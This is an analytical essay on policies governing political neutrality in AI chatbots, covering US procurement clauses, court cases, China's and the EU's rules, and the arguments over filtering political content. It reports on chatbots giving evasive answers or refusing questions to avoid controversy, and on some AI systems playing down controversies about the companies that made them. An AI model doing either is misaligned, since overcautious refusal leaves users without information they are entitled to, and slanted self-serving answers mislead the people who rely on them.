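GSA relaxed many other terms in June but tightened this one. It removed the words "commercial efforts", and Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) point out in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that a contractor could therefore no longer excuse a violation by citing the model developer's ordinary practices. The June draft also listed the ways an ideology might enter a model, including training data selection, fine-tuning and system prompts. The government would now reveal its benchmarks, but only when it used the results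 against a contractor.

Both companies and civil liberties groups objected. The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, argued that "neutral" and "nonpartisan" are too unclear to translate into technical measures. It also found a contradiction in the June draft, which required contractors to detect and reduce bias. Doing so means adjusting a model's answers, which the neutrality principle could be read as forbidding.

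Many contractors also sell products built on another company's model, which they cannot retrain. Palantir, a data analysis company, called it "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for everything a third party's model does (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). A coalition of contractors told GSA that its members cannot guarantee a model's neutrality.

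Four civil liberties groups, CDT, EFF, Protect Democracy Project and EPIC (2026), argued that the March draft was not itself neutral because it demanded neutrality while naming one set of ideas as dogma, and that a vendor could not satisfy both parts. Removing the reference to DEI answered part of this objection. But EPIC (2026) and three other groups warned in August that undefined principles and the government's own benchmarks would still let officials decide case by case which models comply, and so put political pressure on developers.

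The Business Software Alliance wanted vendors to test their models on recognised public benchmarks, because nobody can build a product to an unknown specification. But vendors can train a model to pass a test if they know the questions, and can pick an easy test if they are allowed to choose. GPT-5.5 did well on Anthropic's test and badly on the Center for AI Safety's, so an official who picked the benchmark after seeing both results could pass or fail the model. GSA could reduce these problems by publishing its definition of bias and its pass mark in advance and keeping only the questions secret.

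The final clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause no longer includes the list of principles or the ban on encoding partisan or ideological judgements. Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to design and train a model that puts accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first and acknowledges uncertainty. They have seven days to tell the government about a material change that makes the model's answers materially more biased.

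The government keeps its right to run automated tests for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content". It may also suspend a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor had fixed the problem. On a $2 million order, a contractor dismissed for cause could owe up to $500,000 for removing the model, on top of any business it lost.

Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law at George Washington University, said "Hallelujah" about the removal of the "unbiased AI principles" from the clause. But *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) also reports that contractors must still supply, on request, documents and testing methods tied to those principles. They may therefore have to document compliance with principles that the clause no longer lists. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) said she did not know exactly what "unsolicited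 ideological content" meant and feared that officials could use the phrase to reject vendors they disliked. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) thought the shorter version of the clause left less room for political abuse but did not eliminate it.

The word "unsolicited" preserves part of the order's exception, since an official who requests a speech has solicited it. The clause has no similar protection for a factual answer that happens to favour one party. For example, a model that reports strong evidence on climate change is following the duty of accuracy, but an official could call the same answer ideological.

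The clause covers purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. It doesn't cover tools that contractors use only inside their own businesses, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, from the law firm Wiley. The clause is provisional, because GSA issued it as a departure from its existing regulations and still plans a formal rulemaking with public comment.

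### The Pentagon, and enforcement so far

In a January 2026 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to create benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days and make them a main criterion for buying AI. R Street's *Tech leader* quotes a critic who accepts that military AI needs accurate outputs but asks what objectivity would mean for a judgement about an adversary's intentions.

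The Pentagon's guidance of 20 October 2026 deals mainly with paperwork. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes three templates: one for choosing which documents to demand, one for telling bidders what to submit, and one with contract language. Compliance with the White House principles is mandatory, but each part of the department can adapt the wording to the purchase and its risks. The White House memo exempts national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, but encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable.

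No agency appears to have publicly cancelled a contract because a model broke the neutrality principle, but GSA's clause and the Pentagon's templates date only from October. The rules may still have had an effect, because a company may change a model to avoid a dispute.

The best-known federal action against an AI company came in early 2026, when Trump told agencies to stop using Claude during a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Nearly a dozen agencies quickly did so, according to CDT, EFF, Protect Democracy Project and EPIC. The dispute was about what the government could do with Claude, not whether its answers leaned left. The four groups still see the order and the ban as parts of one effort to make AI companies serve the administration's political goals. The ban shows that the government can withdraw its business quickly,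 which makes a vague contract term more worrying for vendors.

### Buyer or regulator

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits what the government can do about speech, but the limits are looser when the government spends its own money. The executive order relies on this difference. It states that the government should hesitate to regulate how models work in the private market, but has a duty not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology.

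A law requiring every chatbot sold in the United States to be politically balanced would face serious constitutional problems. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about state laws on social media moderation, the Supreme Court's majority wrote that a state may not change private companies' expression to achieve its own idea of ideological balance. Companies could argue that writing principles for a model and training it to follow them is an editorial choice, like moderating content.

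Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. Unlike a newspaper editor, a chatbot's developer does not choose or read each answer. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a case against Character Technologies, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. Even if the output is not protected, the developer's written principles and the user's interest in receiving information might be.

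The government has much more freedom as a buyer. It can order a history textbook with a particular emphasis, or a chatbot that does not volunteer opinions to passport applicants. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court let the government fund family-planning advice on the condition that the funded projects did not promote abortion.

The government's freedom to attach conditions to its spending has limits. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that groups receiving money to fight HIV had to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The government may set conditions that define the programme it is paying for, but may not use the money to control what recipients say outside it. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from losing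 government work in retaliation for their political speech. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), it held that officials may not coerce private companies in order to punish or suppress views the government dislikes.

These cases suggest that the government has a strong legal position when it specifies how the version of an AI system it buys should behave. GSA's March draft took this approach by applying its tests to the system "as deployed and configured for government users". The government's legal position would be weaker if it refused to buy a neutral federal version because the company's public chatbot leaned left or its executives had criticised the president.

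The technology makes it difficult to separate rules for government purchases from rules for private use. A separate system prompt for federal users costs almost nothing, but training a separate model is expensive. If an agency objects to a political lean that comes from pretraining or post-training, the company may find it cheaper to change the model for everyone. A purchasing rule could then alter the answers that private users receive, although no law requires it. A court would probably have to consider whether the government demanded that result or the company chose it to save money. No court appears to have ruled on the neutrality principle itself.

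### State attorneys general

State attorneys general have also tried using laws against deceiving consumers. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about a test in which chatbots had ranked recent presidents on antisemitism, and some had put Trump last. Bailey suggested that the companies might be misleading people who expected neutral answers, and demanded records about how they design their chatbots. Microsoft got a letter even though its chatbot had reportedly declined to give a ranking.

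If a company advertises a chatbot as politically neutral and knows that it is not, consumers may have a real complaint about the advertisement. But a ranking of presidents is mostly a matter of opinion, and an attorney general who penalises a company for its chatbot's opinion is acting as a regulator. The constitutional objections to such a penalty are therefore much stronger than those to a purchasing rule. A demand for internal records can also be costly and intimidating, even if no lawsuit follows.

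In December 2025, dozens of attorneys general from both parties warned AI companies about chatbots' "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They were mainly concerned about harm to vulnerable people and children, but the same consumer laws could in principle apply to a chatbot that tells each user their politics are right.

State law can also conflict with the federal rules. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* warned that some state laws increasingly require companies to test AI for demographic bias, and that federal officials might treat such testing as prohibited ideological content. The final clause reduces this risk by dropping the ban on ideological judgements, but leaves "ideological content" undefined.

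### China's rules

Chinese law restricts the political content of chatbots offered to the public. The government's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold the "core socialist values". They prohibit content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules do not apply to models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in mainland China.

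A technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024 turns these duties into numbers:

| Part of the system | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Training text | Reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful |
| Questions the model should refuse (at least 500) | Refuse at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer (at least 500) | Refuse no more than 5% |
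| Sampled answers to test questions | At least 90% acceptable |

The questions a model should answer include some on China's political system, history and heroes, so a company cannot comply by making its chatbot avoid politics. The model has to discuss these subjects in an acceptable way, which gives companies a reason to shape its answers in training as well as block certain requests.

These tests are far more precise than anything in the American rules, which shows that precision alone does not make a standard fair. Chinese companies know what percentage they have to reach, but the state decides which answers are acceptable. American vendors have no pass mark, but they can challenge a decision in court and, if they lose, can still sell the same model to private customers.

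Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu, political scientists at Stanford and Princeton, asked Chinese and Western models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's model refused 36% of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama models refused fewer than 3%. When the Chinese models did reply, their answers also tended to be shorter and less accurate.

The rules are a likely cause but not the only possible one. Chinese models may have learned from more of the state-media text that Waight and colleagues traced, and that text would affect their answers even without the rules. But Chinese-language text alone is a weak explanation for why the Chinese models refused more often in English as well as in Chinese. The blocking message that DeepSeek's service returns on some topics also suggests deliberate control.

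Pan and Xu's result is specific to Chinese politics. In the Oversight Board's wider test, DeepSeek's models refused no more often than some American ones. To isolate the effect of the rules, researchers would need to compare versions of the same model from before and after a company prepared it for Chinese approval, but companies do not usually release both.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, deals with particular uses and risks of AI. It bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. A mild political lean in an ordinary answer would almost certainly not fall under this ban. EU law does not require chatbots to be politically neutral, match public opinion or give parties equal space.

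The Act also classes AI systems as high-risk if their intended purpose is to influence an election or the way people vote. Their providers' duties include risk management, documentation and human oversight. Software that only helps a campaign organise its work is exempt. The classification depends on intended use, so it more clearly fits a chatbot that a campaign builds to win votes than a general assistant that sometimes answers questions about parties.

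In the EU, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The EU's voluntary code of practice lists harmful manipulation as one of these risks. Under a separate law, the Digital Services Act, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess their effects on elections and public debate. X, where Grok replies to users in public, is one of these platforms.

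A company could therefore have to examine whether its chatbot misleads voters and act on what it finds, but it would not have to move the chatbot's answers to the political centre. Such an assessment might consider evidence such as the Dutch regulator's finding that chatbots steered voters towards two parties. The EU approach avoids giving officials a definition of neutrality to enforce, but it also largely leaves companies to decide how to handle a consistent, undeclared political lean in their chatbots.

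## Whether developers should filter political content

Laws in the United States and Europe let developers decide how their chatbots handle most political questions. Whether they should filter political content depends on the kind of content, because a good reason for correcting a false claim may not justify refusing to write a campaign speech. The table uses American tariffs as an example.

| Content | Example | Main reason to filter it | Where the reason stops |
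|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | An answer that foreign exporters pay tariffs to US customs (importers do) | The user wants correct information | An opinion contains no error to correct |
| Unrequested opinions | A user asks which goods a tariff covers, and the answer adds that tariffs are foolish | The user did not ask, and the model talks to millions of people | The user may ask for an argument |
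| Unequal help | A strong essay for free trade and a feeble one for tariffs | Users on both sides deserve the same service | True and false claims do not deserve equal support |
| Partisan text on request | A fiery speech for tariffs | Other people may mistake it for sincere human opinion | The user knows what it is |

The reason for filtering factual errors is different from the reason for filtering opinions. A developer that treated every politically sensitive statement as an opinion would stop its model from answering factual questions, such as who pays a tariff. Treating opinions as errors would lead the model to tell users which political outcomes they should prefer.

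Unequal help is the easiest of the four to justify filtering, because a developer can notice that its model argues better for one side of the tariff debate without deciding whether tariffs are a good idea. Requested partisan text is the hardest, because it does not deceive the user who requested it. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic distinguishes sincere assertions from performative ones, which both parties know are not the speaker's own view, and treats a persuasive essay as performative. A user could deceive others by posting the essay under a hundred false names, but the deception would come from the false names, regardless of which side the essay takes.

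### The case for filtering

The usual argument for filtering is that a few companies reach a great many people, users cannot easily see a model's political lean, and nobody chose that lean. On this view, an accident of training influences public opinion without anyone's consent, which is a reason for the companies to correct it.

In late 2025 the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall estimated in *AI’s Political Architecture* that one in five Americans already asked ChatGPT about politics. There is a precedent for regulating media because of their reach. From 1949 to 1987 the Fairness Doctrine required American broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views, partly because frequencies were scarce and the market could not guarantee that listeners heard every side.

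Chatbots are not scarce in the way that broadcast frequencies are, and regulators dropped the fairness doctrine partly because Americans had gained so many other sources of news. Chatbots reach millions of people, but the measured effects of an unintended lean on users' opinions are small and uncertain. More importantly, a company's corrections reach as many people as its accidental biases do. If a developer misjudges what a fair answer about immigration looks like, millions of people will get the misjudged answer.

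The aim also cannot be a chatbot with no influence. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, imagines training a model until conversations with it leave people's voting intentions unchanged. Such a model would have to withhold good arguments, or even lie, whenever the truth might change someone's mind.

Americans often notice a political lean in a language model's answers when researchers ask them to look for one, but a lean is harder to spot in ordinary use. Hardly anyone who asks for criticism of Christianity will also ask for criticism of Islam to check that the model treats the two religions alike.

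A company could tell users about its model's political lean instead of removing it. That would be less presumptuous, but Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that biased models still influence people who know about the bias. A general warning also doesn't help a reader see what a particular answer has left out.

Nobody chose the political lean of many models, so nobody can defend it as a considered position. A newspaper's owner can explain why the paper supports a party, but a developer whose raters happened to prefer progressive answers can't give a similar reason for its model's lean. An unchosen view can still be right, though. Models learned to link smoking to cancer from their training text, without anyone deciding that they should. A lean also stops being unchosen once a company has measured it and left it in place.

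So the argument gives good reason not to keep a model's political lean just because it already exists. It gives much less guidance on what should replace that lean, except where the problem is unequal help and the remedy is equal help.

### The case against, and the replies

#### No neutral point exists

Critics of filtering often point out that developers have no neutral position to filter towards. Fisher and colleagues accept this and add some practical difficulties. A company cannot foresee all the consequences of an answer, and outsiders cannot verify the company's intentions. A model that is neutral on average can also give a particular user a one-sided answer, because its answers vary.

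They take their reply from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that neutrality can be a matter of degree. A developer can then ask which of two answers is closer to neutral without knowing exactly what a fully neutral answer would be. The ratings that Stray and colleagues collected suggest that developers can do this. The table gives average approval across 20 contested American issues, on a scale from 0 (everyone strongly disapproved) to 1 (everyone strongly approved).

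| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4, told to be balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The balanced answers gave each side a short paragraph and ended by acknowledging the trade-offs. Each side's approval of them was only 0.06 lower than its approval of an answer that argued its own case. Approval of Grok's default answers was just as even between the two sides, but both liked them less than the balanced answers, so equal approval alone is a weak standard.

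Some groups resisted balanced answers more than the averages show. Conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer on abortion than for one on their side, and liberals' approval was 14% lower on moving police funding to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute such drops to people who object to seeing the other side at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin". People can also approve of answers that aren't true. Stray and colleagues expect that the need to satisfy both sides will encourage accuracy, but they tested only questions of value.

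#### Balance can distort the facts

If a model must present two sides of everything, it will sometimes make a weak claim look as credible as a strong one. Fisher and colleagues add that one side may have better information available than the other, so a model that draws on both equally may have to use worse sources.

Hall (2026), in *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics*, argues that a model should set out the main perspectives and trade-offs when evidence is mixed or values compete, but state the conclusion when the evidence is overwhelming. Hall warns that some models present every side so persistently that users may not learn what is actually going on.

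But accuracy cannot fully replace balance because, as Stray points out, a writer can mislead people using only true statements. An answer that listed ten real drawbacks of tariffs and none of their benefits would pass a fact-check.

Someone also has to decide which questions the evidence has settled. Hall, who calls this "enormously difficult," wants companies to publish how they decide and not to hand the decision to a single group of experts.

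Some values are hardly disputed, which complicates a rule that models should state facts but give balanced answers about values. Fisher and colleagues turned 48 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into questions, and thought a model should answer them directly. GPT-4o did so 64.6% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several viewpoints in 68.8% of its answers and avoided the question in another 16.7%. Both models are now old, but the difficulty remains, because few people want a balanced answer about whether slavery is wrong, even though evidence alone cannot prove that it is.

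#### Filtering is itself a political choice

A developer that decides which values are beyond dispute is taking a political position, even if it does so in the name of neutrality. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes two hypothetical governments. One is worried about safety and bars chatbots from explaining how to build weapons or encouraging self-harm. The other is worried about liberal bias and orders chatbots to offer diverse viewpoints. Both orders change what chatbots write, so a person who welcomes one and fears the other needs a reason beyond a dislike of interference.

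Even a sincere attempt at balance can favour somebody. Hall concedes that neutral models could reinforce the status quo and that "There's no clean solution to this", according to Stanford's business school. Hall advises companies to decide which values they will not compromise on and which they are willing to treat neutrally.

The best reply to the objection that filtering is political is that leaving a known lean in place is a political choice too. Developers can at least choose rules they would accept without knowing which side the rules will help. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* offers such a rule by defining bias as inconsistent treatment rather than strong opinion. In its example, a person who hates cats but dislikes all other animals just as much is not biased against cats. People can still disagree about which cases are alike, but they can argue about that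 in public.

#### Filtering makes models evasive

Critics of the Fairness Doctrine claimed many broadcasters avoided controversial subjects so they would not have to give airtime to everyone. A developer that fears complaints has a similar incentive. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a user who asks what share of a budget should go to schools and learns only that pupils are between 5 and 18 years old. An outright refusal could do more harm, for instance by keeping members of a minority from learning their rights.

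The risk of evasive answers is a strong objection to careless filtering, but developers can forbid evasion as well as partisanship. Anthropic's constitution describes deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy as "epistemic cowardice" and a breach of honesty. Developers can also reward answers that are both substantive and balanced, though the best published evidence that this works comes from one small model.

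#### Owners and governments can capture the power to filter

Once a company has the tools to adjust political answers, its owner can use them for other ends. In July 2025 an X user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Elon Musk apologised for the answer and promised, "Will fix in the morning". The next day, according to Brookings, a new version named low fertility rates instead. The New York Times compared the May and July versions and found that Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half the questions.

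An owner can influence an AI system in ways that aren't partisan. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) reports that some AI systems play down controversies about the companies that made them, which a test for left-right bias would miss.

Governments can pressure developers without giving them orders. According to The New Republic, Meta advertised Llama 4 in April 2025 as having a political lean "comparable to Grok". Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, publicly accused Anthropic of pushing liberal ideology. During the administration's later dispute with Anthropic over weapons and surveillance, Defense Secretary Hegseth said that his department's AI "will not be woke". Accusing a company of political bias can therefore be useful in a dispute about something else.

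This is the hardest objection to answer, because good intentions today do not bind the next owner or government. But a company that promised never to filter would still have the tools. Published rules and slow, documented changes would make abuse easier to spot. Brookings likewise warns against leaving political answers to "the whims of one-off edits". Hall wants evaluators who are independent of both companies and the state, since the companies have commercial interests and the state has political ones. (Hall also advises Forum AI, which is building evaluations of this kind.)

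### Positions in the middle

Most people in this debate defend one of four approaches other than removing all political content or leaving a model exactly as training made it. A company can combine these four approaches.

Fisher and colleagues propose that developers approximate neutrality as closely as is practical in each answer. A model would plainly answer a question about where to vote, present the reasonable views on a disputed opinion, and refuse a request for something harmful. Hall and Stray also want neutral defaults on questions of value. In Schaul's Washington Post article, Hall said that people like it when a model tries to describe all the arguments, and was surprised that only Gemini usually did so.

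In *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026), Ceren Budak, a University of Michigan professor who studies technology and political polarisation, says neutrality is "only one of the values that we actually care about". She worries more about harm, especially to people who are already vulnerable. She also thinks that companies' decisions can introduce biases beyond partisan politics, and wants companies to make their values clear so that users know what they are using. Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label" that would show a model's economic and social lean, its training sources and the make-up of the teams that built it, with separate labels for different countries.

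Hall's evidence about what users like does not rebut Budak's argument, because an answer users like can still harm someone who never reads it. But disclosure alone does not settle what a developer's model should write, since a company can disclose any values.

**User choice.** In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to make ChatGPT's default as neutral as possible, but argued that the solution was to let users personalise it, because people disagree about what "neutral" means. This gives up the uniform treatment that Fisher and colleagues write as

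M(x | K) ≈ M(x | L)

where M is the model's answer to question x, and K and L are facts about two different users. Giving up that rule is reasonable when a user openly asks for a socialist or conservative analysis. It is harder to defend when the model guesses. In *Don’t Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, Hall cites research suggesting that people prefer chatbots that share their politics, even though these chatbots leave them less informed.

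**Many models with different views.** If companies offered models with a range of politics, no single company would seem to dictate values to everyone. Fisher and colleagues call this "neutrality through diversity" and express it as a requirement that the answers of n models vary by more than some threshold k:

Var(M₁(x), …, Mₙ(x)) > k

However, models can differ from one another and still all lean the same way. Suppose three models score −9, −5 and −1 on a scale where negative numbers mean left. Their variance is 10.7, the same as for three models that score −4, 0 and 4, but a user choosing from the first group could not find a right-leaning model.

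Stray argues that such a market would steer people into comfortable bubbles, and that no company can work out the correct position on every dispute in the world. He cites research showing that models' answers about which country Nagorno-Karabakh belongs to depended on whether the question was in Armenian or Azerbaijani. A company can hardly plan for every such question, so its models need a sensible default. Stray and colleagues would allow openly partisan models as long as there are also several widely trusted neutral ones.

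### Five test cases

The table shows what a model would do under three of these positions. In a market of many models, a person could get any of these answers, depending on which chatbot they used.

| Request | Approximate neutrality | Disclosure | User choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are people causing climate change? | Yes, with balance only on what to do about it | An answer that follows the company's published values | Yes, unless the user asks for a sceptic's view |
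| Should the US overturn *Citizens United*? | The case for each side, with no verdict | A verdict is allowed if the company discloses the lean | Both sides, unless the user asks for one |
| Should the US conquer territory for resources? | Depends on whether supporters count as a significant side | A "no" that rests on a declared value | "No" or both sides by default, an argument for conquest on request |
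| Criticise Christianity, then Islam | The same rules for both | Different rules are allowed if published | As harsh or gentle as the user wants |
| Write a one-sided essay | Yes, and an equally good one for the other side | Yes, with a label | Yes |

The evidence settles the cause of climate change, so an answer that changes with the user's settings or choice of chatbot will mislead someone. Equal approval from left and right would also be the wrong target, because an answer vague enough to please everyone would obscure this fact. If developers disclosed political lean with labels based on party opinion, the correct answer could be labeled as left-leaning.

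A model can be firm without ignoring a sceptic's arguments. Stray suggests giving a user who believes the earth is flat the best arguments for that view, in the hope that the arguments for a round earth will be more convincing. Giving flat-earth arguments to everyone who asks about the earth's shape would waste their time.

*Citizens United*, a 2010 Supreme Court decision, loosened restrictions on corporate spending in elections. In the Post's test, OpenAI's model favoured overturning it, while Google's and Anthropic's models presented opposing views. Approximate neutrality works well here because two people can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether free speech matters more than limiting the influence of money. The model should still correct mistakes, such as the belief that the decision let corporations give money directly to candidates. If developers only disclosed a model's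 political bias, a student trying to understand the case could still get a one-sided answer.

When asked about conquest for resources, Gemini gave both sides. No other model in the Post's test offered an argument for conquest. Few readers would accept Gemini's answer as a sensible default. Separating facts from values does not help, because the question is mainly about values.

Stray would include only significant positions, those that many people hold or that have consequences for many people. That probably excludes support for conquest in ordinary times. But if a popular leader took up the idea, the rule would require the model to present it as a serious option. Stray accepts this, arguing that it is better for such beliefs to fail on their merits once they matter. The rule also gives propagandists a reason to make a position look more popular than it is.

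Companies could instead declare a few values non-negotiable, as Hall advises. A model could then reject wars of conquest by default and still explain to a history student how past empires justified them. This also takes account of Budak's concern about harm, but the list would have to be short and public, because an owner could easily extend it.

A model should treat similar requests about Christianity and Islam consistently, but consistency is not enough, since a model could consistently refuse both requests or rant against both groups of believers. A better rule would let a model criticise the doctrines and institutions of any religion but not condemn its followers as a group. The two answers would still differ in content because the religions have different histories.

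Someone who shares Budak's concern for vulnerable people might want gentler criticism of Islam where Muslims are a minority. The same reasoning would protect Christianity in countries where Christians are a minority, and the model may have no information about where its reader lives. Disclosure is the least acceptable standard here, because a company could meet it while protecting one religion more than another, as long as it said so. User choice is little better if a Christian and a Muslim each hear only about the faults of the other's religion.

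Nearly every position on filtering would have the model write a one-sided political essay when asked. Approximate neutrality would prevent this only if a developer applied it to each answer separately. In Stray and colleagues' study, answers that argued one side got less than 0.5 approval from the other side, so a model trained to equalise approval of every answer would never write a persuasive essay. The sensible test is whether the model would write the opposing essay equally well.

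An essay that denies human-caused climate change is a hard case for a model meant to help both sides equally. Equal help would require the essay to be as persuasive as the opposing one, but accuracy rules out invented evidence. The model could write the strongest case that real evidence allows, perhaps by stressing uncertainty about how severe the warming will be, and tell the user which claims the evidence contradicts. That essay would be weaker than the opposing one and would not satisfy a user who wanted made-up statistics.
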